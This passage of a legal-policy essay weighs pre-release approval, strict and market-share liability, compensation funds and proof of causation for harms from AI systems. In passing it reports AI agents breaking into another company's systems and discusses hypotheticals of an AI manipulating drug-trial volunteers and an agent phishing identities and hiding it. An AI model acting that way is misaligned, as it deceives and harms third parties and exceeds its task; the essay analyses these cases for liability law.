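The workplace comparison is accurate, but it supports both sides. The Labor Department also has to go to a federal court when workers are in imminent danger. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the court can then issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

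Anthropic's fear of abuse is plausible after June, when officials restricted its models in what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". But that fear is a reason to demand a quick hearing after a suspension, with published grounds. It doesn't explain why the judge should consider only one side's losses, and neither does Cimino's reply on blocking, as Mowshowitz reprints it.

Anthropic also resisted a stronger power in separate Senate talks, where it objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk, which relayed a report by Punchbowl. On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged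 mistakes. His account does not fit easily with the spokesperson's statement in October that the bill "represents the proposals" in Anthropic's framework.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a rival outline. They want developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more, with outside checks and civil penalties. States could pass stricter laws. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, argued for approval on the grounds that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government would also have emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

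Maloy's phrase and the emergency power put the burden of proof on different parties. Unconvincing homework doesn't make a developer an immediate danger, so somebody would still have to prove the danger before the government could stop the release. For Maloy's words to work as a rule, the bill will need a separate provision that keeps a model off the market until its developer has met the duty.

### Objections to approval

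Critics worry that requiring approval would protect the largest companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The economics behind the charge are sound. A safety file that cost $20 million to prepare would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% at one with $50 million. Drug companies already pay the FDA more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data, though the agency can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

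Lawmakers answer by exempting small developers. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describes its targets as "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The exemption protects start-ups for now, but it fits the precautionary argument badly. If training gets cheaper, a small company will be able to build a model that only a large one could have built two years earlier, and the virus that model might help somebody make will be just as dangerous. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would fit the argument better than one based on revenue, but the regulator would have to test small companies' models to find out which ones meet it.

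Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for drugs. A medicine can stay on the market for decades after a ten-month review, while AI developers often replace their leading models within a year and update them in between. If every update needed a new application, a developer that found a dangerous fault might have to leave it in place while it waited for permission to fix it. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer file a plan for future changes, including the tests it will run on each, and then make those changes without asking again. The plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, which excludes most of what distinguishes a new general-purpose model from earlier ones. Separately, delay keeps useful systems from people, and how much harm that does depends on how large the benefits are.

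Some opponents think requiring approval would be unconstitutional as well as slow. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed permits for advanced AI in 2024, Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called its bill a system of "prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, was unimpressed, mainly because he expects Cato to say this about almost any such bill. The objection still deserves an answer. The judge in *Garcia* wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that ruling applied only to that stage of the case. A law that kept a model off the market because it might help people make weapons would be easier to defend than one that did so because of the views in its output.

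The remaining objection is that regulators don't know enough to judge the evidence, because developers employ many of the specialists and can usually pay them more. Supporters reply that a regulator needs less expertise to find gaps in a developer's case than to prove that a system is unsafe. Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide without knowing what it did to a foetus, because the firm hadn't shown it was safe.

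But her success depended on her independence. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, American regulators left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and they didn't understand the full danger of a flight-control system until two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing formally had to show that the aircraft was safe, but the people checking its case depended too heavily on Boeing. Evaluators that a developer chooses and pays would be open to the same pressure. Anthropic's draft would then leave the decision to a judge, who would probably know less about AI than the Commerce Department's staff and would not have to defer to their opinion.

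## The view that developers should pay without proof of fault or of individual cause

Product liability suits and approval before release both require somebody to judge whether an AI system was safe enough. Some people would drop that requirement once a system has hurt somebody, and make the developer pay however careful it was. A few would also compensate people who can't prove that the system caused their own injury. These two changes help different claimants. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its systems, so it would gain a lot if it no longer had to show that OpenAI was careless. Anna would gain little from that change, because the evidence on what caused her bleeding would still be evenly balanced.

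### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already hold people strictly liable for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Driving is dangerous but doesn't qualify, because so many people do it.

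AI developers would make the same argument about chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use. Claimants would answer that the dangerous activity is building the most powerful models, which only a few companies do. The Institute's commentary supports the developers' argument, since it counts supplying electricity and gas as common usage even though few companies do it.

Keith Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that courts or state legislatures should apply the doctrine anyway, because safeguards for advanced models are bound to be imperfect and some risk to computer systems will remain whatever the developer does. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, while hacking usually causes financial loss and data theft. Hugging Face's claim could fail for that reason.

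The harm must also come from the danger that justified strict liability. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington state rejected a mink farmer's strict liability claim after distant blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young, because that was not the kind of harm that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. If a court called the model in Anna's case abnormally dangerous because it might help somebody attack a power grid, the developer could similarly argue that harm from a wrong answer about ibuprofen is of a different kind.

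### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts in negligence cases examine too few of the defendant's decisions. When a driver in a heavy SUV runs somebody over, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, without asking whether it should have released such a poorly understood system. If those techniques are inadequate, a developer can use all of them and still owe nothing for the harm its system causes.

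Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in six months would earn $300 million more and cause $400 million in injuries that no established precaution would prevent. A developer that took every established precaution would pay nothing under negligence, so it would release the model now. Under strict liability it would pay $400 million and lose $100 million overall, so it would wait. But strict liability delays the release only if the injured people can prove causation. If they could prove it for half of the losses, the developer would expect to pay $200 million and would still release the model now.

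Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that strict liability, unlike approval before release, doesn't require experts to agree on the risk first. A developer that thinks its model is safe can release it and pay if the model causes harm. This is an advantage for injuries that are common enough for developers to learn from, but much less of one for a rare disaster, because an overconfident developer will release the model and the court will discover the mistake only afterwards.

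Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, so he would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The responsible company would have to compensate those people for their injuries. It would also have to pay punitive damages for the chance that a similar system that hid its aims for longer would do something far worse.

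Whether a developer could pay depends on how many near misses occur for each disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. Courts could add a thousandth of that cost, $1 billion, to the damages for each near miss, and a developer worth $50 billion could pay it. If there are only 10 near misses for each disaster, courts would have to add $100 billion each time, which is more than the developer has. Weil makes the same point and suggests that governments may need approval rules if near misses are rare.

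American law would also be an obstacle. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which a careful developer has not committed. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If compensation for the trial volunteers' injuries came to $2 million, that would suggest a limit of under $20 million, far below the $1 billion. Someone would also have to prove the size and likelihood of a disaster that never happened. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for estimating these, but until they do, proving them may be harder than proving carelessness, which strict liability makes unnecessary.

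### What claimants would still have to prove

Legislatures could avoid the dispute about common usage by declaring AI development abnormally dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, offered American states a model bill that does this, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it applies to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, destroys $1 billion in property or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer could not escape liability by showing that it took care or that the model acted unexpectedly. The group's short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when a few companies keep the relevant design choices secret.

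The bill requires the claimant to prove causation, and it adds to what the claimant must prove when harm is spread over many people. It counts deaths over twelve months together, so 100 suicides linked to one developer's chatbots could qualify as a catastrophe. But a family suing under the bill over one of those suicides would have to prove that the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths. The family would do better to rely on its existing claims for negligence or design defect, which the bill preserves.

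A Rhode Island bill of February 2026, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), has no such threshold. It would make a developer liable, however careful the developer was, if its system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The bill resembles an earlier one that Weil helped design. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides what it did. Under ordinary law, the victims might be unable to sue anyone successfully, because the user could not have known about the theft and the victims can't identify a precaution the developer missed.

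Anna could argue that a careful pharmacist would never have approved the ibuprofen, so she would not need the former employee's testimony. But she must still prove that the answer "factually and proximately" caused her bleeding, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The phishing victims must show that the user neither intended the theft nor caused it by carelessness, which is hard if they can't find the user.

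The bill is also unclear about who loses when the evidence about the system's conduct is evenly balanced. The claimant has to show that the conduct would be negligent in a human, but the developer has a complete defence if it proves that the model met the human standard of care. Both sides therefore bear the burden of proof on almost the same question.

### Injuries with several possible culprits

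Courts have sometimes relaxed proof of causation when the claimant knows that someone in a group caused the harm but not who. In *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters fired at a quail in Charles Summers's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so under the ordinary rule Summers would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the full amount, though Summers could collect it only once.

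That was fair partly because both hunters had been careless and both were in court. Judith Sindell, by contrast, could not sue every company that might have harmed her. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. Around 200 companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and decades later nobody could say whose pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

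Suppose four companies sold identical pills, with market shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and a woman's injury cost her $1 million. Each company would pay in proportion to its share: $500,000, $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000. At least three of them would be paying for an injury they did not cause. Over many claims, though, each company would pay roughly the cost of the harm it did. If 100 women had the same injury, the largest company probably supplied about 50 of them and did $50 million of harm. It would pay each of the 100 women $500,000, also a total of $50 million. If the smallest company had gone bankrupt, California courts would not make the others cover its share, so each woman would receive $900,000.

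In 1989, New York's highest court went further and made DES companies pay damages in proportion to their national market share, even if they could prove that they had not supplied a particular woman's mother. It reasoned that they should pay for the risk they had created.

British judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos dust, and doctors could not tell which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a careless employer was liable if it had materially increased a worker's risk of the disease.

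Four years later, the Lords decided *Barker v Corus*. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and later as a self-employed plasterer. The Lords held that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many old employers and their insurers no longer existed, so this left families without full compensation. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any one responsible employer owes the full amount and can then seek contributions from the rest, so the surviving employers now bear the loss when another has disappeared.

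None of these rules would help Anna, because the other possible cause in her case is an old ulcer, not another company. The closest British case is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), about a premature baby who lost most of his sight after a hospital gave him too much oxygen. Any of four other conditions could have caused the same damage. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen had caused it and ordered a new trial. *Fairchild* left that decision standing, because asbestos was the only possible cause in *Fairchild*.

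### What could replace market share for AI

The cases about several possible culprits fit victims who never dealt with an AI company. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. Suppose she can prove that the thief used one of four companies' models but can't tell which. The drug DES was equally dangerous whoever made it, but AI models refuse harmful requests at very different rates. A court could therefore divide the damages by each company's share of the danger instead of its share of the market.

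The table below does this for a $1 million loss. The fourth column gives the proportion of requests for help with phishing that each model fulfils, assuming that thieves try the models in proportion to their market shares.

| Company | Market share | Pays by market share | Phishing requests fulfilled | Share of all fulfilled requests | Pays by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | 1% | 25% | $250,000 |
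| B | 25% | $250,000 | 2% | 25% | $250,000 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | 4% | 30% | $300,000 |
| D | 10% | $100,000 | 4% | 20% | $200,000 |

Company A pays half as much as it would by market share, because its safeguards work better, and Company D pays twice as much as it would by market share. The method rewards safer models. But a court would need test results that all four companies accept, and thieves probably prefer the models that refuse least. In 2005, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a looser version for lead pigments that were not identical. It let jurors weigh factors such as how toxic each company's pigment was and what the company knew.

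Liability is harder to divide when one company modifies another's model. If a developer's original model refuses 99% of phishing requests and another company retrains it to refuse none, testing both versions would show how much of the danger the second company added. Hilbert suggests a rule from the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each contributor owes its share and has the burden of showing otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let a victim collect full damages from any large developer in the chain, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

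Nobody knows the market share of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Download counts don't help much, because one download can serve a million users or none. The Institute's bill would make the developer pay the full cost of any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, regardless of market share, even if somebody else's modified version caused it. The victim would still have to show which model the attacker started from.

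The harder problem is that a thief can write phishing emails without AI, so a stolen password doesn't show that a chatbot was involved. Mesothelioma, by contrast, is almost always caused by asbestos. If half of the thefts would have happened anyway, dividing all the losses among AI companies would charge them twice what they owe. The same problem arises with only one company, as with the 100 stomach bleeds, 20 of which were caused by a chatbot's advice. Some scholars would have the company pay each of the 100 people a fifth of their losses, because there is a one-in-five chance that the advice caused any given bleed.

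### Compensation funds

A fund can compensate injured people without a lawsuit against the manufacturer. Since 1988 Americans with vaccine injuries have claimed compensation from a federal programme, which Congress created because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The injured person files a claim against the health secretary in a special court and doesn't have to show that anybody was careless.

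The programme uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the presumption by proving that something else probably caused the reaction. People whose injuries aren't in the table must prove that a vaccine caused them. The programme caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and pays the same amount for a death.

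Hilbert reports that about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements let people receive money without a long scientific dispute. They aren't evidence that vaccines caused the injuries, though critics of vaccines sometimes claim they are. An AI fund would have the same problem, because payments to bereaved families would look like admissions that chatbots caused the deaths.

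Anna would win under an AI table that listed stomach bleeding within two weeks of taking a painkiller with a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice. She bled after ten days and has the saved conversation, so the fund would have to prove that the ulcer caused the bleeding, and its evidence shows only that this is as likely as not. She would also win under another rule that Hilbert describes, from American compensation for radiation exposure, which pays when the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

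Suicide would be much harder to put in a table. If the table listed every suicide within a month of using a chatbot, it could include most of the roughly 16,000 deaths a year that would follow chatbot use by coincidence. At $250,000 each, those deaths alone would cost $4 billion a year. The criteria would have to be narrower, for example by covering a suicide only if the chatbot had encouraged it. The fund would then need access to chat logs, doctors to decide which injuries belong in the table, and a procedure for revising the table as models change.

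Congress chose a different design for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As later amended, the act requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, the limit of the operators' liability.

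Pooled insurance makes it more likely that money is available, but claimants still have to prove they are entitled to it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. Federal courts ruled against the plaintiffs in the test cases, who had no admissible evidence that they had received a dose of radiation large enough to cause their illnesses. An AI version of the nuclear scheme would therefore suit a cyberattack with known victims better than illnesses or deaths with several possible causes.

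An AI fund would also need a way to decide who pays into it. A tax on revenue would miss free models. Taxing the computing power used to run models would cover them, but it would charge harmless uses as much as dangerous ones. Taxpayers could contribute too, but in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) questions whether governments should underwrite a private technology that isn't as clear a public good as vaccination. Tran also points out that AI harm often crosses borders, so a national fund would need a rule for victims abroad.

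### Objections and replies

Strict liability poses the greatest risk to open-source developers, who may earn nothing from a model, can't watch how people use it and can't withdraw it after release. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, by Kahn (2026), warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only very large training runs, so it would apply to a large company that publishes its best model but not to hobbyists. The Rhode Island bill sets no minimum size and counts someone who retrains an existing model as a developer, so a hobbyist could be liable.

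Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, suggest a compromise for AI regulation in general. Lawmakers could exempt open models until somebody shows that they materially increase a particular risk and that milder measures won't limit it. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator. The exemption is reasonable for today's smaller models, but it would leave a gap in regulation if Sam Altman is right that powerful open-source models will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems".

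Insolvency weakens every version of liability. Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a rule that makes a company pay without proof of fault does little for claimants if the company can't pay. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. It also gives an insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more if the work is poor. But insurers need data to set prices. Tran reports that some are trying out cover for chatbots' false statements, which happen often enough to count, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics.

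Companies also object to paying for harm they did not cause, which can happen in individual cases under market share liability, pooled insurance and funds. The DES arithmetic is a good reply where the product clearly caused the injuries, because each company's total payments roughly match the harm it caused. The reply fails where many of the injuries have nothing to do with AI, because the totals are then wrong too.

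A fund can also make companies less careful. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to prevent $50 million in injuries. If it had to pay for those injuries itself, it would spend the money. If a fund paid and the developer contributed a tenth of the fund's costs, prevention would save it only $5 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend the $10 million. The fund could instead charge each company according to its own record, as American workers' compensation insurance often does, or recover money from careless companies afterwards. But both require tracing injuries to particular companies, which the fund was meant to avoid.

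Weil similarly criticizes the cap on nuclear liability, arguing that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate people but removes the company's reason to care about losses above it. Weil and colleagues therefore describe insurance as a complement to liability, not a replacement for it.

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) objects to strict liability for all AI because AI activities differ too much; a treadmill with AI in it is less dangerous than a demolition robot. Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law justifies treating AI harms differently from other harms. By that reasoning, if a patient has to prove that a pharmacist was careless, a patient should also have to prove that a chatbot's developer was. The Rhode Island bill largely answers this objection, because it makes the developer pay only when the system does something that would be wrongful for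 a human. The objection is harder to answer for a bill that covers every injury.

### The debate in late 2026

Strict liability gained support in the autumn of 2026 as companies disclosed more attacks by their own agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm also thinks state tort law can already hold developers to account.

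Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, wants something narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI hacking. Hawley said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it preserved their existing claims or covered losses that negligence law doesn't.

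A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A New York bill would go further and make developers strictly liable when their largest models injure people who weren't using them. The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Limiting the rule to third parties fits Weil's argument that users can at least switch to a safer product, but it would exclude Anna and nearly all the families in the San Francisco suits.

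OpenAI has asked for a single federal framework. One of its staff, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned Illinois lawmakers of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports. Weil replies that strict liability creates no patchwork, since a company that pays for all the harm it causes has no separate procedures to follow in each state. This is true of procedures, but the New York, Rhode Island and Future of Life Institute bills differ on whose injuries count and which defences a developer has, so what a company owes for the same incident would depend on where it happened.

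The Trump administration also supports liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that this would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Existing law also requires far more proof than Ohm and Weil want. Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly, whereas strict liability would require proof only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which OpenAI has largely conceded.

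## Whether one person's harm can be traced to an AI system

Anna has lost most versions of her case because nobody can say whether the tablets or the old ulcer made her bleed. Every rule that makes a developer pay for a particular injury, including strict liability, requires an answer to that kind of question or a presumption in place of one. American courts have faced such questions most often in toxic torts, which are suits over drugs, chemicals and dust that may have made people ill. The courts' methods suit some AI harms much better than others.

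### Whether a product can cause the harm at all

For general causation, courts mostly rely on epidemiology, the study of how often diseases occur in different groups. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who were exposed to something and people who weren't, and count the illnesses in each group. In a case-control study, they start with sick people and compare their past exposure with that of similar healthy people, which is quicker when the disease is rare. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) covers both designs for American judges, along with the errors that can produce a false result.

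The usual result is a relative risk, the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among the others. A relative risk above one doesn't prove causation. Coffee drinkers might have more lung cancer only because more of them smoke. In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before calling such a link causal:

- how strong the link is
- whether different researchers find it in different places
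- whether the exposure goes with one particular disease
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether a mechanism is plausible
- whether the link fits what else is known about the disease
- whether removing the exposure reduces the disease
- whether similar exposures have similar effects

Hill didn't intend a checklist. Only the timing is indispensable, since an exposure can't cause an illness that came before it.

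The leading American case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Kozinski, 1995), concerns Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women took. Two children with malformed limbs sued its maker. Nobody knew how any drug causes such defects, but Kozinski wrote for the Ninth Circuit that good statistics can make up for an unknown mechanism. If 50 people with nothing in common except a restaurant get food poisoning on the same night, the food was probably bad, even if none is left to test. The children had no comparable statistics. No published study had linked the drug to birth defects, and their experts relied on reanalysed data, animal tests and the drug's chemical resemblance to others. The court excluded the testimony, under rules that the next section covers, and the children lost.

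### Whether it caused this person's harm

Doctors usually establish specific causation by elimination. They list the possible causes of an illness, then use the patient's history and test results to rule causes out. If a camera had shown Anna's old ulcer fully healed and a fresh wound elsewhere in her stomach, her doctor could have ruled out the ulcer.

The method fails when most cases have no known cause, because an expert can't rule out causes that nobody has identified. Only one expert in the Bendectin case was willing to say that the drug had injured the two children. Kozinski rejected his testimony because the expert could not explain how he had eliminated every other possible cause.

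When elimination fails, claimants can fall back on the figures for the whole group. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size that differ only in whether they used a product. The unexposed group has B cases of some harm, which is the background rate, and the exposed group has O cases. About B of the exposed people would have come to harm anyway, so the product added O − B cases. The chance that it caused any given case among the exposed is therefore (O − B)/O. Dividing the top and bottom by B, and writing RR for the relative risk O/B, gives:

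probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

This is more than one half only when the relative risk is above two, which is why Kozinski wanted evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. He added in a footnote that a smaller figure might be enough if other evidence about the claimant supported it. A California appeals court later applied the rule to Actos, a diabetes drug. Tortini, a blog by a lawyer critical of weak causation evidence, quotes a passage from that decision that gives ratios for bladder cancer of between 2.54 and 6.97. Under the formula, those correspond to probabilities of 61% and 86%.

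Anna could use the same arithmetic. Petersen and colleagues (2024) studied more than 50,000 Danish patients on blood thinners and found 1.79 times as much bleeding while they were taking ibuprofen, and 4.10 times as much with naproxen, another common painkiller. These ratios give a probability of causation of 44% for ibuprofen and 76% for naproxen. On these figures alone, Anna would lose, but she would have won if the chatbot had given her the same wrong answer about naproxen.

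The rule produces odd totals when many people are injured. The table shows two products, each with 100 background cases, on the assumption that every injury costs $100,000 and everybody sues.

| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among exposed people | 150 | 250 |
| Cases the product caused | 50 | 150 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 60% |
| Cost of the harm it caused | $5 million | $15 million |
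| Paid under the ordinary rule | $0 | $25 million |
| Paid in proportion to probability | $5 million | $15 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the maker of Product 1 pays nothing for 50 injuries, and the maker of Product 2 pays for 100 injuries that would have happened anyway. Liability also jumps at the threshold, from nothing for a product with 199 cases to $20.1 million for one with 201.

Proportional payment would give each person $33,333 for Product 1 and $60,000 for Product 2, so each maker would pay exactly for the harm it did. But no individual would get the right amount. The 50 people whom Product 1 injured would lose two-thirds of their compensation, and the other 100 would receive money for injuries it did not cause. Proportional payment is also impractical for small risks, because a relative risk of 1.02 would entitle each person to about $2,000, less than an expert's fee.

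American courts mostly keep the all-or-nothing rule, with an exception in some states for medical negligence. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but Washington's supreme court let a jury consider the claim. Regulators don't have to meet the same threshold. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may restrict a substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship". Product 1 could therefore fail a safety review even though none of its victims could win in court.

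### Harm that comes sooner

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in the late 1980s that the formula can understate the probability of causation. It counts people who would have stayed well throughout the study without the product, but misses people the product made ill sooner who would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose Product 1 also brought the illness forward by ten years in 40 of its 100 background cases. It would then have harmed 90 of the 150 people, or 60%, but the formula would still give 33%. If the study is sound and the product protects nobody, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation.

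The American Law Institute made a similar point in its summary of tort law. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for particular periods after exposure, so illness that the exposure hastened shows up as extra cases in the early years. That helps, but the same gap remains within each period, because researchers can't tell from a count of extra cases which of the other cases the product also hastened.

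A company that hastens a suicide has caused the death, even if the person might have died later anyway. A jury could therefore accept OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and still find that the company caused his death, if it found that OpenAI had hastened it. The number of years he lost would affect the damages.

An average can also hide big differences between people. Suppose a chatbot triples the risk of psychosis in users with a family history of it and doesn't change the risk for anyone else, and that each group would have 50 cases without the chatbot. With it, the first group has 150 cases and the second has 50, so the overall relative risk is two. The formula gives each case a 50% probability of having been caused by the chatbot, but the right figure is 67% for users with a family history and zero for the rest.

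### Whether statistics alone should be enough

Some people would not let a claimant win on figures like these even if they were accurate. Their standard example is a bus that injures a woman at night. No witness saw its colour, but one company runs 80% of the buses in town, and all of its buses are blue. Most people think she should not win against that company on this evidence, but they would let her win if a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court of Massachusetts held that a company's licence to run buses on the street where an accident happened was not enough to show that the bus belonged to it.

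The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson said the difference lies in how the evidence arises. The witness says "blue" because the bus looked blue to her, whereas the company would run 80% of the buses whichever one had hit the woman. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) emphasised incentives. If market share were enough, the blue company would pay for every such accident, although it caused only 80% of them, and its rival would pay for none, so neither would save money by driving more carefully on a particular night.

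Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence is uncertain, including eyewitness evidence, and that refusing to use the figures produces more mistakes. If 100 women sued the blue company, the court would be wrong 80 times if they all lost and 20 times if they all won.

The argument from incentives is much weaker against relative risk. A developer that makes its chatbot safer reduces the relative risk, and so what it may have to pay, whereas a bus company doesn't reduce its market share by driving well. Thomson's objection still applies, because a relative risk doesn't show what happened to Anna in particular. Courts tolerate this limitation in toxic torts partly because better evidence often doesn't exist. Chatbot cases often do have better evidence, since there is usually a record of the conversation.

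### Studies of chatbots and mental health

Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran one of the largest experiments. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. People who used it more tended to end up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much time people spent beyond the minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't give a relative risk for using one.

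Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 American adults. About 10% used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher than other people's. Even if the whole difference were causal and the relative risk were 1.3, the probability of causation would be only 23%. The researchers also measured use and symptoms at the same time, so the survey doesn't establish that the exposure came first, which is Hill's one indispensable point.

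Evidence on more serious harm comes mainly from individual cases. Researchers led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and reported in 2026 that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening their delusions. The true number could be much higher, because the researchers could find only what clinicians had written down. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these patients might have got worse anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate doesn't show how many people were in crisis because of ChatGPT.

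Chatbots can also help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, more than in the waiting-list group. Chatbot companies can cite this result as evidence of benefit, but it also makes it harder to argue that conversations with software can't affect someone's mental health.

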